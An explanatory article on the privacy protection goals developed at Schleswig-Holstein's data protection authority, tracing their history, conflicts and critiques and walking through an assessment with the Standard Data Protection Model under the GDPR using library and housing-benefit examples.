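# The privacy protection goals of Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority and the Standard Data Protection Model

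## The authority in Kiel and the origin of the three privacy goals

The privacy protection goals are properties that any processing of personal data should have. Three come from IT security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Between 2000 and 2010, specialists in Kiel and Dresden worked out three more. Unlinkability means nobody combines personal data across purposes. Transparency means the people concerned, the organisation and the regulator can each follow what happens to the data. Intervenability means people can exercise their rights and the organisation can correct or stop the processing. The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, later built all six into its Standard Data Protection Model (SDM) and added data minimisation as a seventh. The SDM is a method for choosing and checking safeguards under the General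 Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has applied since 25 May 2018.

Much of this work took place at the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (ULD), the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein.

### The ULD and its people

The ULD supervises public bodies and private companies and is also responsible for freedom of information (Hansen, 2022, *Practical problems in enforcing Data Protection by Design & by Default*). Anyone who thinks an organisation is misusing their data can complain to the ULD, which investigates and reaches an assessment. Its corrective powers under Article 58 of the GDPR include warning an organisation before processing starts, reprimanding it afterwards and imposing a fine. It can also order the organisation to honour a person's request, correct or erase data, or stop the processing. The organisation can challenge any of these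 decisions in court.

The ULD rarely imposes fines. In 2025 it received more than 2,200 reports of privacy violations, about 40 percent more than the year before, and processed 775 data breach reports, according to MLex's *Schleswig-Holstein sees 40% increase in reports of data offenses* (2026). It imposed five fines, totaling just over €280,000. Hansen said in the Gothenburg talk that complaint-driven work is limited because complaints reach only the visible part of a system, investigators mostly arrive after the fact, and the system may change during the investigation.

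The ULD has also long done research, and its role in the history of the goals comes from that work. In *Die Neuen Schutzziele*, Rost (2010) counted 40 staff, seven of whom worked on projects. The projects included PRIME and FIDIS, both on managing digital identities, and AN.ON, a service for using the internet anonymously.

Marit Hansen, a computer scientist, joined the authority in 1995. In July 2015 the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Pirates and the SSW, the party of the Danish minority, nominated her as state commissioner (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz*, 2015). She took office that September. At the farewell ceremony for her predecessor, Thilo Weichert, the state's premier called him Germany's best-known data protection advocate (Albig, *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert*, 2015). The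 Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, who had not signed the first nomination, joined the second in 2020 (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz*, 2020).

ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), the annual report published in April, still names her on its title page as commissioner and head of the authority. On 30 September 2026, however, ntv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026) reported that Ambrock would soon succeed her as state commissioner. Anyone writing to the commissioner by name should first check who holds the post.

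Martin Rost, also of the ULD, has promoted the goals for most of their existence. He presented them for the ULD in 2010 and was still doing so in September 2025.

### The GDPR terms an assessment depends on

When a town library lends e-books through an app, the town decides why and how the app processes personal data. This makes the town the controller, which is legally responsible for the processing, and the readers the data subjects. The library collects loan records to run its lending. Purpose limitation, one of the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, bars it from later using them for an incompatible purpose, such as working out which residents might welcome a political mailing. Article 5 also requires lawfulness, fairness and transparency, data minimisation, accuracy, storage limitation, and integrity and confidentiality. Finally, it requires accountability, which means that the controller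 must be able to show that it complies.

The GDPR is concerned with risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons. People trained in other kinds of risk management regularly get this wrong. If a library's loan records reveal that a reader has been borrowing books about debt or cancer, the relevant risk is to the reader. Any embarrassment or legal costs for the library belong in a separate analysis.

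Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them, before starting any processing that is likely to bring a high risk. Hansen (2024), in *How to implement data protection*, concluded that high-risk processing is unlawful unless the controller first reduces the risk. Article 25 also requires the controller to build in safeguards from the design stage and to choose default settings under which the system processes only the data needed for each purpose.

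None of these articles specifies what an engineer should install. A legal principle has to be translated into concrete measures, such as a deletion schedule or a separate database, and the protection goals are one way of organising that translation.

### What the security goals leave out

IT security had already solved a similar translation problem. By 2010, as Rost noted then, security specialists had been working with protection goals for about twenty years, and each of the three classic goals came with typical safeguards:

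- Availability: data and procedures are there in time and work properly. The main safeguard is redundancy, such as a second server.
- Confidentiality: only authorised people get access. The main safeguards are encryption and the separation of roles.
- Integrity: data stay intact, complete and attributable to their source. The main safeguard is to compare hash values (short digital fingerprints of the data) before and after.

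Suppose the town library secures its data well by encrypting its database, separating its administrators' roles, checking its hashes and running a spare server. It could still keep every loan record for thirty years, combine the records with the town's housing files and refuse to tell readers about it. Outsiders would struggle to break in, and the library would violate none of the three security goals, because everyone handling the data would have its authorisation.

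Hansen explains the gap with the stock characters of cryptography textbooks. Alice sends Bob a message, and Eve tries to listen in. Eve is the adversary in IT security, but in data protection the adversary is Bob, or at least he is one of them. Encryption protects Alice's message on its way to Bob but doesn't limit what he does with it.

*Wie viel IT-Grundschutz „steckt“ im SDM?* (Rost 2025) describes a procedural difference between the SDM and IT-Grundschutz, the security method of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). In IT-Grundschutz, the attackers are hackers, outside organisations and the organisation's own staff acting without authority, and the analyst asks what damage the organisation would suffer. In the SDM, the main attacker is the organisation that processes the data.

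In computer science, an attacker is any party with the power to observe or interfere, including a police force acting lawfully. The word carries no moral judgement, so an assessor can apply it to a well-meaning town library without accusing it of anything. Lawyers tend to hear it as an accusation, a misunderstanding Hansen addresses in Bialski and Bachmann's interview *The terms of anonymity*.

The distinction affects which safeguards an organisation chooses. Rost cites a brochure from HiScout, the maker of a compliance tool, which treats personal data as a subset of the organisation's own information and suggests choosing data protection measures from the existing security pool. He objects that this pool lacks some essential measures: anonymisation, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), the separation of data sets, and logging to prove compliance. Data protection and information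 security sometimes even conflict. A security officer wants to keep backups for a long time in case the system fails, while a data subject may be entitled to have data deleted, including from backups. Rost thinks such conflicts are manageable, though occasionally expensive to resolve. In this case, the organisation can recopy the backup without the deleted records.

Data protection presupposes security, but by this argument security alone is not enough. The security side has accepted much of this. The BSI warns in the data protection module of its 2023 catalogue that an institution may set the protection need of personal data too low because it has failed to separate the risks to people from the risks to itself.

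### From anonymity research to protection goals

The earliest origin of the three privacy goals is a dispute about terminology. In 2000 Hannes Federrath, then a visiting scholar in Berkeley, organised a workshop there on privacy-enhancing technologies. Hansen attended, along with several people from the team of Andreas Pfitzmann, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Dresden. She recalls in *The terms of anonymity* that much of the discussion was about mixes, which are relay servers that collect messages from many senders, shuffle them and pass them on so that an observer cannot tell who wrote to whom. The American side favoured a separate route for each message, as in the Tor network. The German side favoured a fixed chain of relays whose operators were known and under contract. The participants lacked common terms for comparing the two designs, and the law did not provide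 them, because Schleswig-Holstein and the federal government defined anonymisation differently.

Pfitzmann and Hansen set out to define the terms in a paper first published in 2000. They revised it repeatedly until 2010, taking comments from anyone. Bialski and Bachmann date the first draft to 1999, slightly before the workshop. The paper considers a network in which senders pass messages to recipients while an attacker tries to learn something. A person is anonymous if the attacker cannot sufficiently identify that person within a set of people. Two items, such as messages, are unlinkable if the attacker cannot connect them.

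Unlinkability comes from this work, but the early concept is narrower than the later goal. Hansen says that the paper dealt with communication networks and never properly addressed databases, where anyone who wants to work with the data must be able to read them. A regulator mostly deals with databases. She stopped updating the paper after Pfitzmann died, partly because the two had always argued over every word, and partly because she had become head of a supervisory authority. The legal definitions differ from the technical ones, and in that role a change to the paper could have looked political.

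A study that the ULD wrote with Pfitzmann's group for the federal research ministry shows the step from networks to organisations. *Verkettung digitaler Identitäten* (Hansen, Hansen et al., 2007) examines what happens when someone links the many digital identities a person has as citizen, customer or caller. Marit Hansen edited it with Sebastian Meissner, and Rost and Pfitzmann were among the thirteen contributors. The study describes organisations as "linkage machines" that join up data to make decisions. It divides the process into roles: one party assigns identifiers, others collect, link and analyse the data, another makes the decision, and the data subject is affected by it. If an error occurs at any stage, the data subject may find it very hard to locate it and have it corrected.

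Hansen and colleagues conclude that self-determination rests on two conditions. People must be able to see which linkages exist or are possible, and have some control over them. The three later goals are easy to recognize here. The whole study is about linkage, which is the concern of unlinkability. The first condition is transparency, and the second, together with the call for effective ways to correct errors, comes close to intervenability. But Hansen and colleagues do not yet present these as a set of protection goals alongside the classic three.

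Pfitzmann contributed more to another line of work, which treated the goals as a system. Rost's 2025 timeline traces it back to two articles from 2000, one by Pfitzmann with Wolf and one with Federrath. In 2007 Pfitzmann advised the Federal Constitutional Court and stressed that protection goals have to be weighed against one another. The court was preparing its judgment of February 2008, which recognised a fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems. Also in 2008, Pfitzmann, Hansen and Rost discussed protection goals in connection with identity management. The evidence for these discussions is a single line that Rost wrote seventeen years later, but it fits well with the 2007 study, on which all three had worked.

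Rost and Pfitzmann set out the new system in "Datenschutz-Schutzziele – revisited", published in the journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit* in June 2009. Some accounts wrongly credit Hansen with the article. The goals themselves are best described as joint work by all three, since Hansen contributed through the terminology paper, the 2007 study and the discussions of 2008. Her own papers on the goals followed in 2011 and 2015.

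German data protection law already contained protection goals. In October 2010 Rost listed seven states whose acts had an identical catalogue of six: confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity, auditability and transparency. Transparency was limited to adequate documentation. Rost objected that the catalogue was unsystematic, since auditability was a form of transparency and authenticity a form of integrity. Other goals, such as anonymity and findability, were also candidates, and there was no rule for deciding when the list was complete. Of the three privacy goals, only unlinkability and intervenability were new. Ordering them into a system with transparency, confidentiality, integrity and availability was meant to supply the missing rule.

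The goals also had a practical motive. Rost quoted Bettina Gayk, an official of the North Rhine-Westphalian authority, who said that two to two and a half staff supervised workplace monitoring there for 700,000 companies plus the public sector, which meant roughly one inspection per company every thousand years. Goals that organisations could understand, and that outsiders could check largely by automated means, seemed to offer a way to make supervision more feasible.

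The DSK quickly took up the idea and in March 2010 recommended adding protection goals to the Federal Data Protection Act, which contained none. Schleswig-Holstein was not among the seven states on Rost's list that October either, and it added the new goals to its own act only afterwards. The GDPR then forced the state to rewrite its law. The bill, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Gesetz zur Anpassung des Datenschutzrechts an die Verordnung (EU) 2016/679*, contained a new state data protection act and a separate act establishing the ULD. Article 5 of the GDPR names transparency, integrity and confidentiality among its principles but does not mention unlinkability or intervenability, so anyone who relies on those two goals has to derive them from other duties in the regulation.

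## What each goal demands and where the goals conflict

Hansen, Jensen and Rost (2015), in *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering*, gave each of the six goals a one-sentence definition. Meiko Jensen was then a colleague of the other two at the ULD. Confidentiality, integrity and availability keep their meanings from IT security, with two additions: they cover the services that process the data as well as the data, and availability means that people always get access in a form they can understand and process. In plain words, the definitions of the three privacy goals are:

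- Unlinkability: nobody can link data across domains. A domain is an area with a common purpose and context, such as library lending.
- Transparency: people can understand and reconstruct all processing at any time, including its legal, technical and organisational setting.
- Intervenability: intervention is possible in all processing, ongoing or planned.

These definitions use strict terms such as "all" and "always", and no real system fully meets all six. A controller has to decide how much of each goal its processing needs. Hansen also specified in *Data Protection by Design* (2017) that the three security goals apply from the data subject's perspective. For the town library, availability therefore includes a reader's access to their own loan record.

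In 2015 Hansen and colleagues still treated data minimisation as an aspect of unlinkability and of confidentiality, but Hansen's 2017 slides show it as an addition to the six goals. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Data minimisation has to be checked separately because a controller can violate it without linking any data. For example, the library might ask every reader for their profession and marital status, store both in the lending database and never pass them on. The data would stay in one domain, but the library does not need them.

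### Linkage control and the three privacy goals

Hansen calls the common concern behind the privacy goals linkage control. *User-controlled identity management* (2008) identifies it as a key concept underlying all privacy issues. Hansen called it an essence of privacy in a paper for a summer school in Trento in September 2011, published as *Top 10 Mistakes in System Design from a Privacy Perspective* (2012). As in the 2007 study, the concern is a chain of parties that ends in a decision about someone, such as worse credit terms, a higher price or a suspicion. Unlinkability limits such linkages, and the other two goals let people see and contest them.

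Unlinkability requires that people, including the controller's own staff, be unable to link data. Zwingelberg and Hansen (2012), in *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems*, allowed a weaker version in which linking would at least take disproportionate effort. They compared the national electronic identity cards of the time. The Swedish and Estonian cards carried the national personal number, which both authorities and companies used, so anyone holding two data sets could match them. Finland and Denmark had introduced a separate derived number, and the German card contained only its own serial number.

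Besides separate identifiers, a controller can use separate databases, or ask for proof of a single attribute, such as being over 18, instead of a name. In its *Analysis of Privacy-by-Design EU Legislation on Digital Public Infrastructures*, the digital rights group epicenter.works lists pairwise pseudonyms among the safeguards against tracking. These give a person a different identifier at each organisation, so two organisations cannot match people by comparing identifiers.

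An assessor can check for a failure of unlinkability by trying to join two data sets collected for different purposes. If both contain the same customer number, their records can be matched directly. Even without one, name and date of birth are often enough for a match. Removing names may not help much either. In 2006 AOL published three months of search requests that it described as anonymised. Hansen corrects this to "pseudonymised" in *Privacy and data protection by design* (2015), the slides of a talk in Luxembourg. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, which still linked all of that user's searches.

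Zwingelberg and Hansen wanted transparency for everyone involved before, during and after the processing. A person needs information beforehand to give valid consent, and a controller needs it to choose a system. Afterwards, both need to find out what happened. Logging, breach notifications and documentation of data flows all serve this goal.

A good test is to pick one record and ask the controller where the data came from, who has seen them, who received them and on what legal basis. Hansen's Luxembourg talk described two cases in which nobody could have answered these questions. When psychiatric data appeared on the internet in November 2011, investigators found a chain of service providers with oral contracts or none, a one-person software company and accounts unchanged for ten years. In the same year, police using online investigation software said they had only rented it and did not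 know how it worked.

The 2015 definition of intervenability leaves open who may intervene. *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, 2015) names three parties. Data subjects must be able to have data corrected or erased, withdraw consent and dispute a decision. Controllers must be able to stop or change their own processing, including outsourced processing. Supervisory authorities must be able to order changes. The techniques include a stop button for running processes, manual override of automated decisions, and a help desk that provides a single point of contact without centralizing data collection.

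Hansen's example of a failure is an assisted-living home where sensors and cameras, some of them in the beds, call for help when a resident falls and does not get up. For liability reasons, nobody can switch them off, so residents, guests and carers cannot have an unobserved visit. A temporary off switch would solve this but would also shift the liability if the resident fell while the system was off, so the operator also needs a legal arrangement.

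Failures of intervenability rarely show up in documents, so an assessor should submit a test request for erasure, time it, and check whether the data remains in backups or with service providers.

The ULD collected the ten mistakes in the Trento paper during its daily work. Hansen presented ten "challenges" in Luxembourg, one of them still headed "Mistake 8". Hansen does not sort them by goal, so the last column below is a suggestion for which check should catch each one.

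| Design mistake | Typical form | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Storage by default | Developers keep data for debugging or in case someone needs them; erasure is often incomplete | Data minimisation |
| Linkability by default | One central database holds everything, and only access rights separate the purposes | Unlinkability |
| Real identity by default | The database has fields for first and last name where a pseudonym would do | Data minimisation |
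| Function creep | Designers treat reuse for new purposes as a feature | Unlinkability |
| Fuzzy information | System descriptions are sloppy and responsibilities unclear | Transparency |
| Defective consent | The provider ticks the box in advance or offers "take it or leave it" | Intervenability |
| Careless use of third parties | Nobody considers where the data are and who can reach them there | Transparency, confidentiality |
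| Little support for intervention | Users have little control and cannot easily leave | Intervenability |
| No view of the life cycle | The service starts without an exit strategy | Intervenability |
| Changing assumptions | Nobody documented the original assumptions or manages changes | Transparency |

### Three axes

Hansen and colleagues arranged the six goals in a six-pointed star, with each goal opposite the one it conflicts with. At the extreme, confidentiality allows access only to authorised parties, while availability gives everybody full access. Full integrity rules out any change to the data or the process, both defined by the organisation, whereas full intervenability permits every kind of change, as defined by the individual. Full unlinkability leaves no linkable data and discloses nothing about the process, while full transparency makes all data linkable and discloses everything.

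None of these extremes is desirable. The axes are useful because they prompt an assessor to check the opposite goal whenever a measure strengthens one. Zwingelberg and Hansen gave the example of an archive that has to be complete. Making it unalterable also prevents anyone from erasing a person's data.

Many conflicts shrink once the assessor specifies the parties. Data can be confidential towards outsiders and still available to the staff who need them, so Zwingelberg and Hansen denied that balancing the goals is a zero-sum game. The law may also give one goal more weight. In their example, regional statistics on energy consumption that nobody can trace to a household may need no confidentiality for privacy purposes, but some countries forbid sending detailed figures abroad because they could reveal preparations for war. The other goals may still matter for such statistics, for instance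 if a company treats people differently according to their region.

Goals on different axes can also conflict. Strong unlinkability can hinder intervenability, because a library that can no longer tell which records belong to a reader cannot correct them for that reader.

### A worked conflict: the access log

Suppose the library's lending system records every time an employee opens a reader's account, logging the time, the employee's name, the reader's number and the titles on the screen. The log serves transparency well, because a reader who suspects that a neighbour on the staff has been looking up their loans can find out, and the library can show the ULD who opened the account.

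It is also a new collection of personal data. An employer can sort it by employee to see how fast each librarian works and when they take breaks. It can also be sorted by reader to show who borrowed what, and this information may remain after the library has deleted the loan record itself. Hansen complained in Luxembourg that even privacy assessments often leave out log files and temporary files.

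The library can reduce the conflict in several ways:

- It records that an employee opened the account and leaves out the titles. The reader's question was who looked, and the log can answer that without a copy of the loans.
- It replaces employees' names with codes. The data protection officer keeps the key, and it takes two people to look up a name.
- It stores the log apart from the lending system and permits its use only for investigating access, which excludes performance reviews.
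- It deletes entries automatically after a fixed period, say six months. If the system seals each day's entries with a hash value, the library can delete whole days without breaking the seal on the rest.
- It switches off the extra logging from the test phase before real readers use the system.

With these choices, the library cannot answer the reader's question after six months, and without the titles it cannot tell exactly what the employee saw. These limits are probably acceptable for an ordinary lending library. A psychiatric clinic may need to keep its log longer, because improper access would do more harm there and patients may discover it late. The clinic would then need stricter control over who reads the log.

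Sometimes a different design works better than a smaller log. ISRG, the non-profit organisation behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, discusses digital identity wallets, from which websites can request proof of a person's attributes. Some websites may ask for more than they need. A government could prevent this by requiring its approval for each request, but it would then learn which sites people use, and this supervision would create the most sensitive data set in the system.

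### From "cannot be linked" to "not used for another purpose"

The 2015 definition of unlinkability says that data "cannot be linked" across domains, while the DSK's version in the SDM says that controllers must not join up personal data or process them for another purpose. The German terms reflect this difference, since *Nichtverkettbarkeit* means that linking is impossible and *Nichtverkettung* means that it does not happen. English texts use "unlinkability" for both.

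The newer meaning is closer to the law, because it matches purpose limitation. It is also achievable for ordinary databases, even though some of them will always be technically linkable to some degree. The library and the town's housing office, for example, both need people's names in their files. The newer meaning also covers misuse that involves no linking, such as picking recipients for a political mailing from the loan records alone.

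The loss is considerable, though, because when linking is merely forbidden rather than impossible, Alice has to trust Bob, the main attacker, to obey the ban. Huysmans raised the same problem about identification keys that are unique across a whole government. Officials may link files illegally if the keys make it easy, and Huysmans asked whether procedures for administrative staff are enough protection.

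An assessor can recover most of the older meaning by asking, for any two data sets, which rule forbids joining them and what would stop an employee who tried. If the only barrier is a written policy, the risk analysis should assume that the data sets can be joined.

### Objections to the goals

Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, objected that engineers promise data protection by design without stating which concept of data protection they mean. He compared this to promising "democracy by design" without choosing between direct and representative democracy. If privacy means secrecy, the right design prevents the processing altogether, whereas fair treatment requires a design that sets conditions for the processing. Pohle was criticizing the whole field and mentioned the 2015 goals only as one example of a means.

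Pohle's objection can be partly answered. Hansen's 2017 talk starts from the imbalance of power between organisations and individuals, and the SDM is tied to the GDPR, which meets Pohle's demand that engineers identify the law they are implementing. But his point still applies when goals conflict. Suppose a reader agrees to let the library link their loans with the town's event bookings in order to get recommendations. Someone who understands data protection as individual control will see no problem, while someone who understands it as a limit on the power of organisations may want to keep the files apart anyway. The six definitions don't settle which view should prevail. They also can't establish whether processing is lawful, as Zwingelberg and Hansen stressed, so the legal basis needs to be examined separately.

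Porcedda (2019), in *‘Privacy by Design’ in EU Law*, tested how well the goals fit the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which splits privacy into two rights. Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. She took the six goals from *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014), which Hansen co-wrote for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and combined them with those of LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats. She then broke each right into its components and looked for a goal that matched each component.

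The fit with Article 8 is good. Purpose limitation corresponds to unlinkability, confidentiality and intervenability, for example, and the rights of data subjects to intervenability and transparency. Only the requirement of a legal basis has no counterpart. Under Article 7, Porcedda found matches for communications and the home, but none for family life, personal identity, mental and physical integrity or personal development. The exact result depends on her list of components, parts of which she calls experimental. (Anyone copying definitions from the paper should also know that its comparison table swaps integrity and availability.)

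Article 8 is a fair benchmark for the goals, since they were meant for data protection, but a DPIA has to cover risks to all rights and freedoms. An assessor who only goes through the seven goals may overlook harm to family life, for example if a leaked loan record could set off a custody dispute.

The goals' own proponents acknowledge that measurement is a weakness. In her 2015 talk *Protection Goals for Privacy Auditing and Privacy Engineering*, Hansen called intervenability "hard to formalise and to measure". Intervenability often depends on things outside the IT system, and it requires a running system with clear responsibilities, so a prototype reveals little about it. Researchers had also proposed far fewer techniques for it than for data minimisation.

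Hansen's audit scheme handles this by combining numbers with descriptions. Availability can have a numerical target, while for confidentiality the auditor may specify who has access. For intervenability, an assessor can measure how long a correction takes or check whether the stop button works. Such figures need care, because a library could achieve a fast response time by rejecting every erasure request within an hour.

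### NIST's objectives and LINDDUN

PRIPARE (2015), a European research project, summarised the ULD's goals and two related approaches in a contribution to international standardisation. One, from NIST, the US standards agency, adds three privacy engineering objectives to the classic security goals. Predictability means that individuals and operators can make reliable assumptions about the processing. Manageability means that the system allows detailed administration of the data, including changing, deleting and selectively disclosing them. Disassociability means that the system processes data without connecting them to people or devices more than its operation requires.

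NIST's privacy engineering objectives of predictability, manageability and disassociability roughly parallel transparency, intervenability and unlinkability, but they give the organisation more leeway. Disassociability is judged against the system's operational requirements, which the organisation usually sets, while unlinkability is judged against the purpose and context of the data. The German goals are therefore better suited to work under the GDPR.

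LINDDUN, by contrast, starts with threats. The analyst draws a diagram of the data flows and checks each element against seven categories: linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Non-repudiation means that someone can prove who did what, and a data protection specialist would find it odd to see this listed as a threat. Porcedda pointed out that it threatens a whistleblower, but that an authority needs it to hold a controller accountable. She also found no counterpart to intervenability in LINDDUN. Its developers have since closed this gap by expanding the unawareness category to include "unintervenability".

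An assessor can combine LINDDUN with the goals. LINDDUN's diagram is useful for finding forgotten data stores, such as the library's access log, and the goals then help the assessor choose measures for those stores.

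## Running an assessment with the Standard Data Protection Model

Controllers can use the SDM to plan and check their own processing, and supervisory authorities can use it for advice and inspections.

### Versions and legal status

Version 0.9 dates from 2015. In November 2016 the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) took approving note of version 1.0, *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2016), as a trial edition, with Bavaria abstaining. The members unanimously adopted version 1.1, *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2018), in April 2018 and removed the references to older German acts. Version 2.0 followed in November 2019 and version 2.0b, *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2020), in April 2020. The DSK adopted version 3.0, *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2022), on 24 November 2022 and version 3.1, *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2024), on 14 May 2024. Rost lists a version 3.1a for 2025. His timeline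 differs from the dates above, placing version 1.0 in 2015 and version 2 in 2020, so an edition's cover is the better source for citations.

Rost also says that a modernisation of the SDM began in 2025. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Protokoll* (2025), it had produced no new version by December, when the DSK heard only a status report and asked its SDM subgroup to help with European templates for DPIAs. DatenschutzArchiv, a website that collects new documents from the authorities, listed no new version in late November 2026 either, but its list covers only recent documents. Version 3.1a is therefore probably still current. An assessor can check this on the website of the data protection authority in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, which carries the latest versions according to *The standard data protection model*, a page by the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI).

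The SDM adds no duties to those in the GDPR. The measures in its catalogue are not binding in themselves, and a controller may omit one that is unsuitable or disproportionate, or replace it with another of similar effect. The DSK uses the words MUSS, SOLL and SOLLTE in the catalogue only to indicate how critical it considers a measure in a typical case. But anyone who uses the SDM must document where they depart from the catalogue and why.

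The IT-Planungsrat, which coordinates public IT between the federal and state governments, recommends the SDM for public administration, according to ULD's *Neues vom Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2022). The BSI expects organisations that follow IT-Grundschutz to document their reasons if they do not use the SDM's method. This is a "should" in the BSI's catalogue, while compliance with data protection law is a "must". A controller can therefore do without the SDM if it shows in some other way that its measures are adequate.

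### Purpose, legal basis and risk level

The following case is invented. A town processes 12,000 applications for housing benefit a year and wants to replace its software. Applicants report their income, rent and household members, and some enclose proof of a disability to claim an allowance. Caseworkers make all the decisions.

The town first has to settle the purpose and legal basis, because the SDM does not test them. It also has to establish the facts, such as who takes part in the processing and which data pass through which systems, and examine whether the intrusion is proportionate. The town processes the data to decide on applications and pay the benefit, a task the law assigns to it. The DSK recommends also writing down related purposes that the processing does not serve. The town rules out using the data to collect unpaid parking fines or select tenants for its own flats, and its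 IT staff can later use this list to decide which interfaces to leave closed.

Next comes the threshold analysis, which determines whether the risk to people is likely to be high. The DSK suggests four checks, in any order:

- Is the processing on the authority's list of cases that always need a DPIA? The DSK's joint list is for the private sector, so a town needs the one for public bodies in its state.
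- Is it one of the high-risk cases that Article 35(3) of the GDPR names?
- Does it meet at least two of nine criteria from the European data protection authorities? These are scoring, automated decisions with legal or similar effects, systematic monitoring, sensitive or highly personal data, large scale, the matching of data sets, vulnerable people, new technology, and processing that keeps people from a right, service or contract. Two usually mean a high risk, and one can be enough.
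- Do the nature, scope, circumstances or purposes of the processing raise the risk in some other way?

The risk in the town's case is high because details of income and disability are highly personal, and people who depend on the benefit to pay their rent are vulnerable. The scale is probably large too, but the result would be the same with 1,200 applications. The town therefore needs a DPIA.

The DSK distinguishes this initial risk from the risk that remains after the measures. The initial risk determines people's protection need, which is either normal or high and does not change when the controller adds safeguards. Otherwise the town could encrypt its files, downgrade the protection need to normal and then drop the encryption as unnecessary. If the remaining risk is still high, Article 36 requires the town to consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing the data.

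To identify specific risks, the assessor asks what harm people could suffer, which event could cause it, and what acts or circumstances could lead to that event. For example, a family could lose its flat because the benefit arrived two months late, after a failed update locked caseworkers out of the files. The DSK counts unlawful processing as a harm even when nothing else happens to the person. The assessor then rates the severity and likelihood of each risk.

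Some applicants may be hiding from a violent former partner, and a leaked address could endanger their lives. The DSK did not design the catalogue for such very high risks, so the town has to devise its own measures. It could remove these files from the general search and assign them to two named caseworkers.

### The SDM cube

The assessor now breaks the processing into parts small enough to examine. The DSK arranges them in a cube with three axes:

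- Operations: collecting, preparing, storing, editing, using, providing, combining, restricting and removing data. For simpler processing with a normal risk, four phases may be enough: collection, holding, use and removal.
- Levels: the business process, the application with the people who work in it, and the IT infrastructure underneath.
- Goals: the seven protection goals.

At each level, the assessor also identifies the components, which are the data, the systems and services, and the processes. If a system is used in several operations, the assessor needs to examine it for each one.

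With nine operations, the cube has 189 cells. Not every cell needs its own measure, and the DSK advises looking at two axes at a time. Transparency, for instance, takes a different form on each level. When someone applies for housing benefit, the office sends a receipt. To prove this later, the office needs an entry in the software application's log and a technical log in the underlying database.

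The levels are just as useful for assessing deletion. A caseworker who deletes a file in the application may leave a copy in the database and several more in the backups, which belong to the infrastructure. An assessor who looks only at the application would miss these copies.

### From legal duties to measures

The DSK extracted 23 central requirements from the GDPR and assigned 22 of them to the goals. Some appear under more than one goal.

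| Goal | GDPR requirements |
|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Data minimisation, storage limitation, privacy-friendly defaults |
| Availability | Availability, recovery of data, resilience, remedying breaches |
| Integrity | Integrity, accuracy, profiling without errors or discrimination, resilience, remedying breaches, monitoring |
| Confidentiality | Confidentiality, resilience, remedying breaches |
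| Unlinkability | Purpose limitation |
| Transparency | Transparency for data subjects, accountability, monitoring |
| Intervenability | Identifying people who make requests, support for their rights, rectification, erasure, restriction, data portability, intervention in automated decisions, privacy-friendly defaults, remedying breaches |

The remaining requirement is to evaluate the measures regularly, which the DSK covers through a management cycle. An assessor who works only through the goals can easily forget this requirement. In some cases, the duties to manage consent and to carry out orders from a supervisory authority also apply.

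Unlinkability rests on a single requirement, purpose limitation, so an assessor has little to check it against if the stated purpose is vague. Deletion falls under two goals, with data minimisation covering routine deadlines and intervenability covering erasure requests. A system may delete data on schedule but fail to handle requests, or the reverse.

The assessor then picks measures from the catalogue. Rost's count for 2021 was 65 generic measures and about 400 specific ones, grouped into modules. The catalogue is incomplete, and it refers users to IT-Grundschutz for cryptography.

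For a high risk, the DSK recommends applying every catalogue measure required for a normal risk, then adding others from the catalogue and some designed for the specific case. The controller can also strengthen a measure, for example by using longer encryption keys, or protect the measure itself. A log, for instance, needs safeguards such as encryption and signatures that reveal tampering.

One measure for each goal in the town's case might look like this, though a real assessment would need many more:

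- Data minimisation: the online form asks about a disability only if the applicant claims the allowance for it.
- Availability: the IT department can restore the files within one working day and practises this twice a year. The office receives about 48 applications per working day, so a backlog builds up quickly.
- Integrity: a second caseworker approves every change to income or rent that alters a payment.
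- Confidentiality: the application encrypts the files so that database administrators can maintain the system without reading them.
- Unlinkability: each file has a case number that no other department uses, and the treasury receives only the payment details.
- Transparency: a separate server, which the ordinary administrators cannot access, logs who opened each file.
- Intervenability: caseworkers can block a disputed entry while the undisputed part of the benefit is still paid.

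Measures can create new risks, as the library's access log does. Rost therefore recommends involving everyone concerned and treating logging as separate processing, with its own legal basis and threshold analysis.

### Backups and deletion deadlines

The availability measure depends on backups, which can conflict with deletion. Suppose the town has to delete a file ten years after the last payment, and the IT department keeps each monthly backup for three years. The application deletes the file on time, but copies remain in the backups for up to three more years.

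The town should first ask what it needs the old backups for. Recovering from a failure requires recent data. Keeping old copies as evidence for auditors is archiving, a different purpose that needs its own legal basis. The town therefore cuts the retention period to six months, which should be long enough to notice data that a fault has slowly corrupted.

This still leaves a gap of six months. According to Rost, the backups can be recopied without the deleted records, even if the media can be written only once. This suits an individual applicant entitled to immediate erasure, and the IT department now has six monthly backups to rewrite instead of 36. But about 1,000 files reach their routine deadline every month, and recopying all the backups each time would be laborious.

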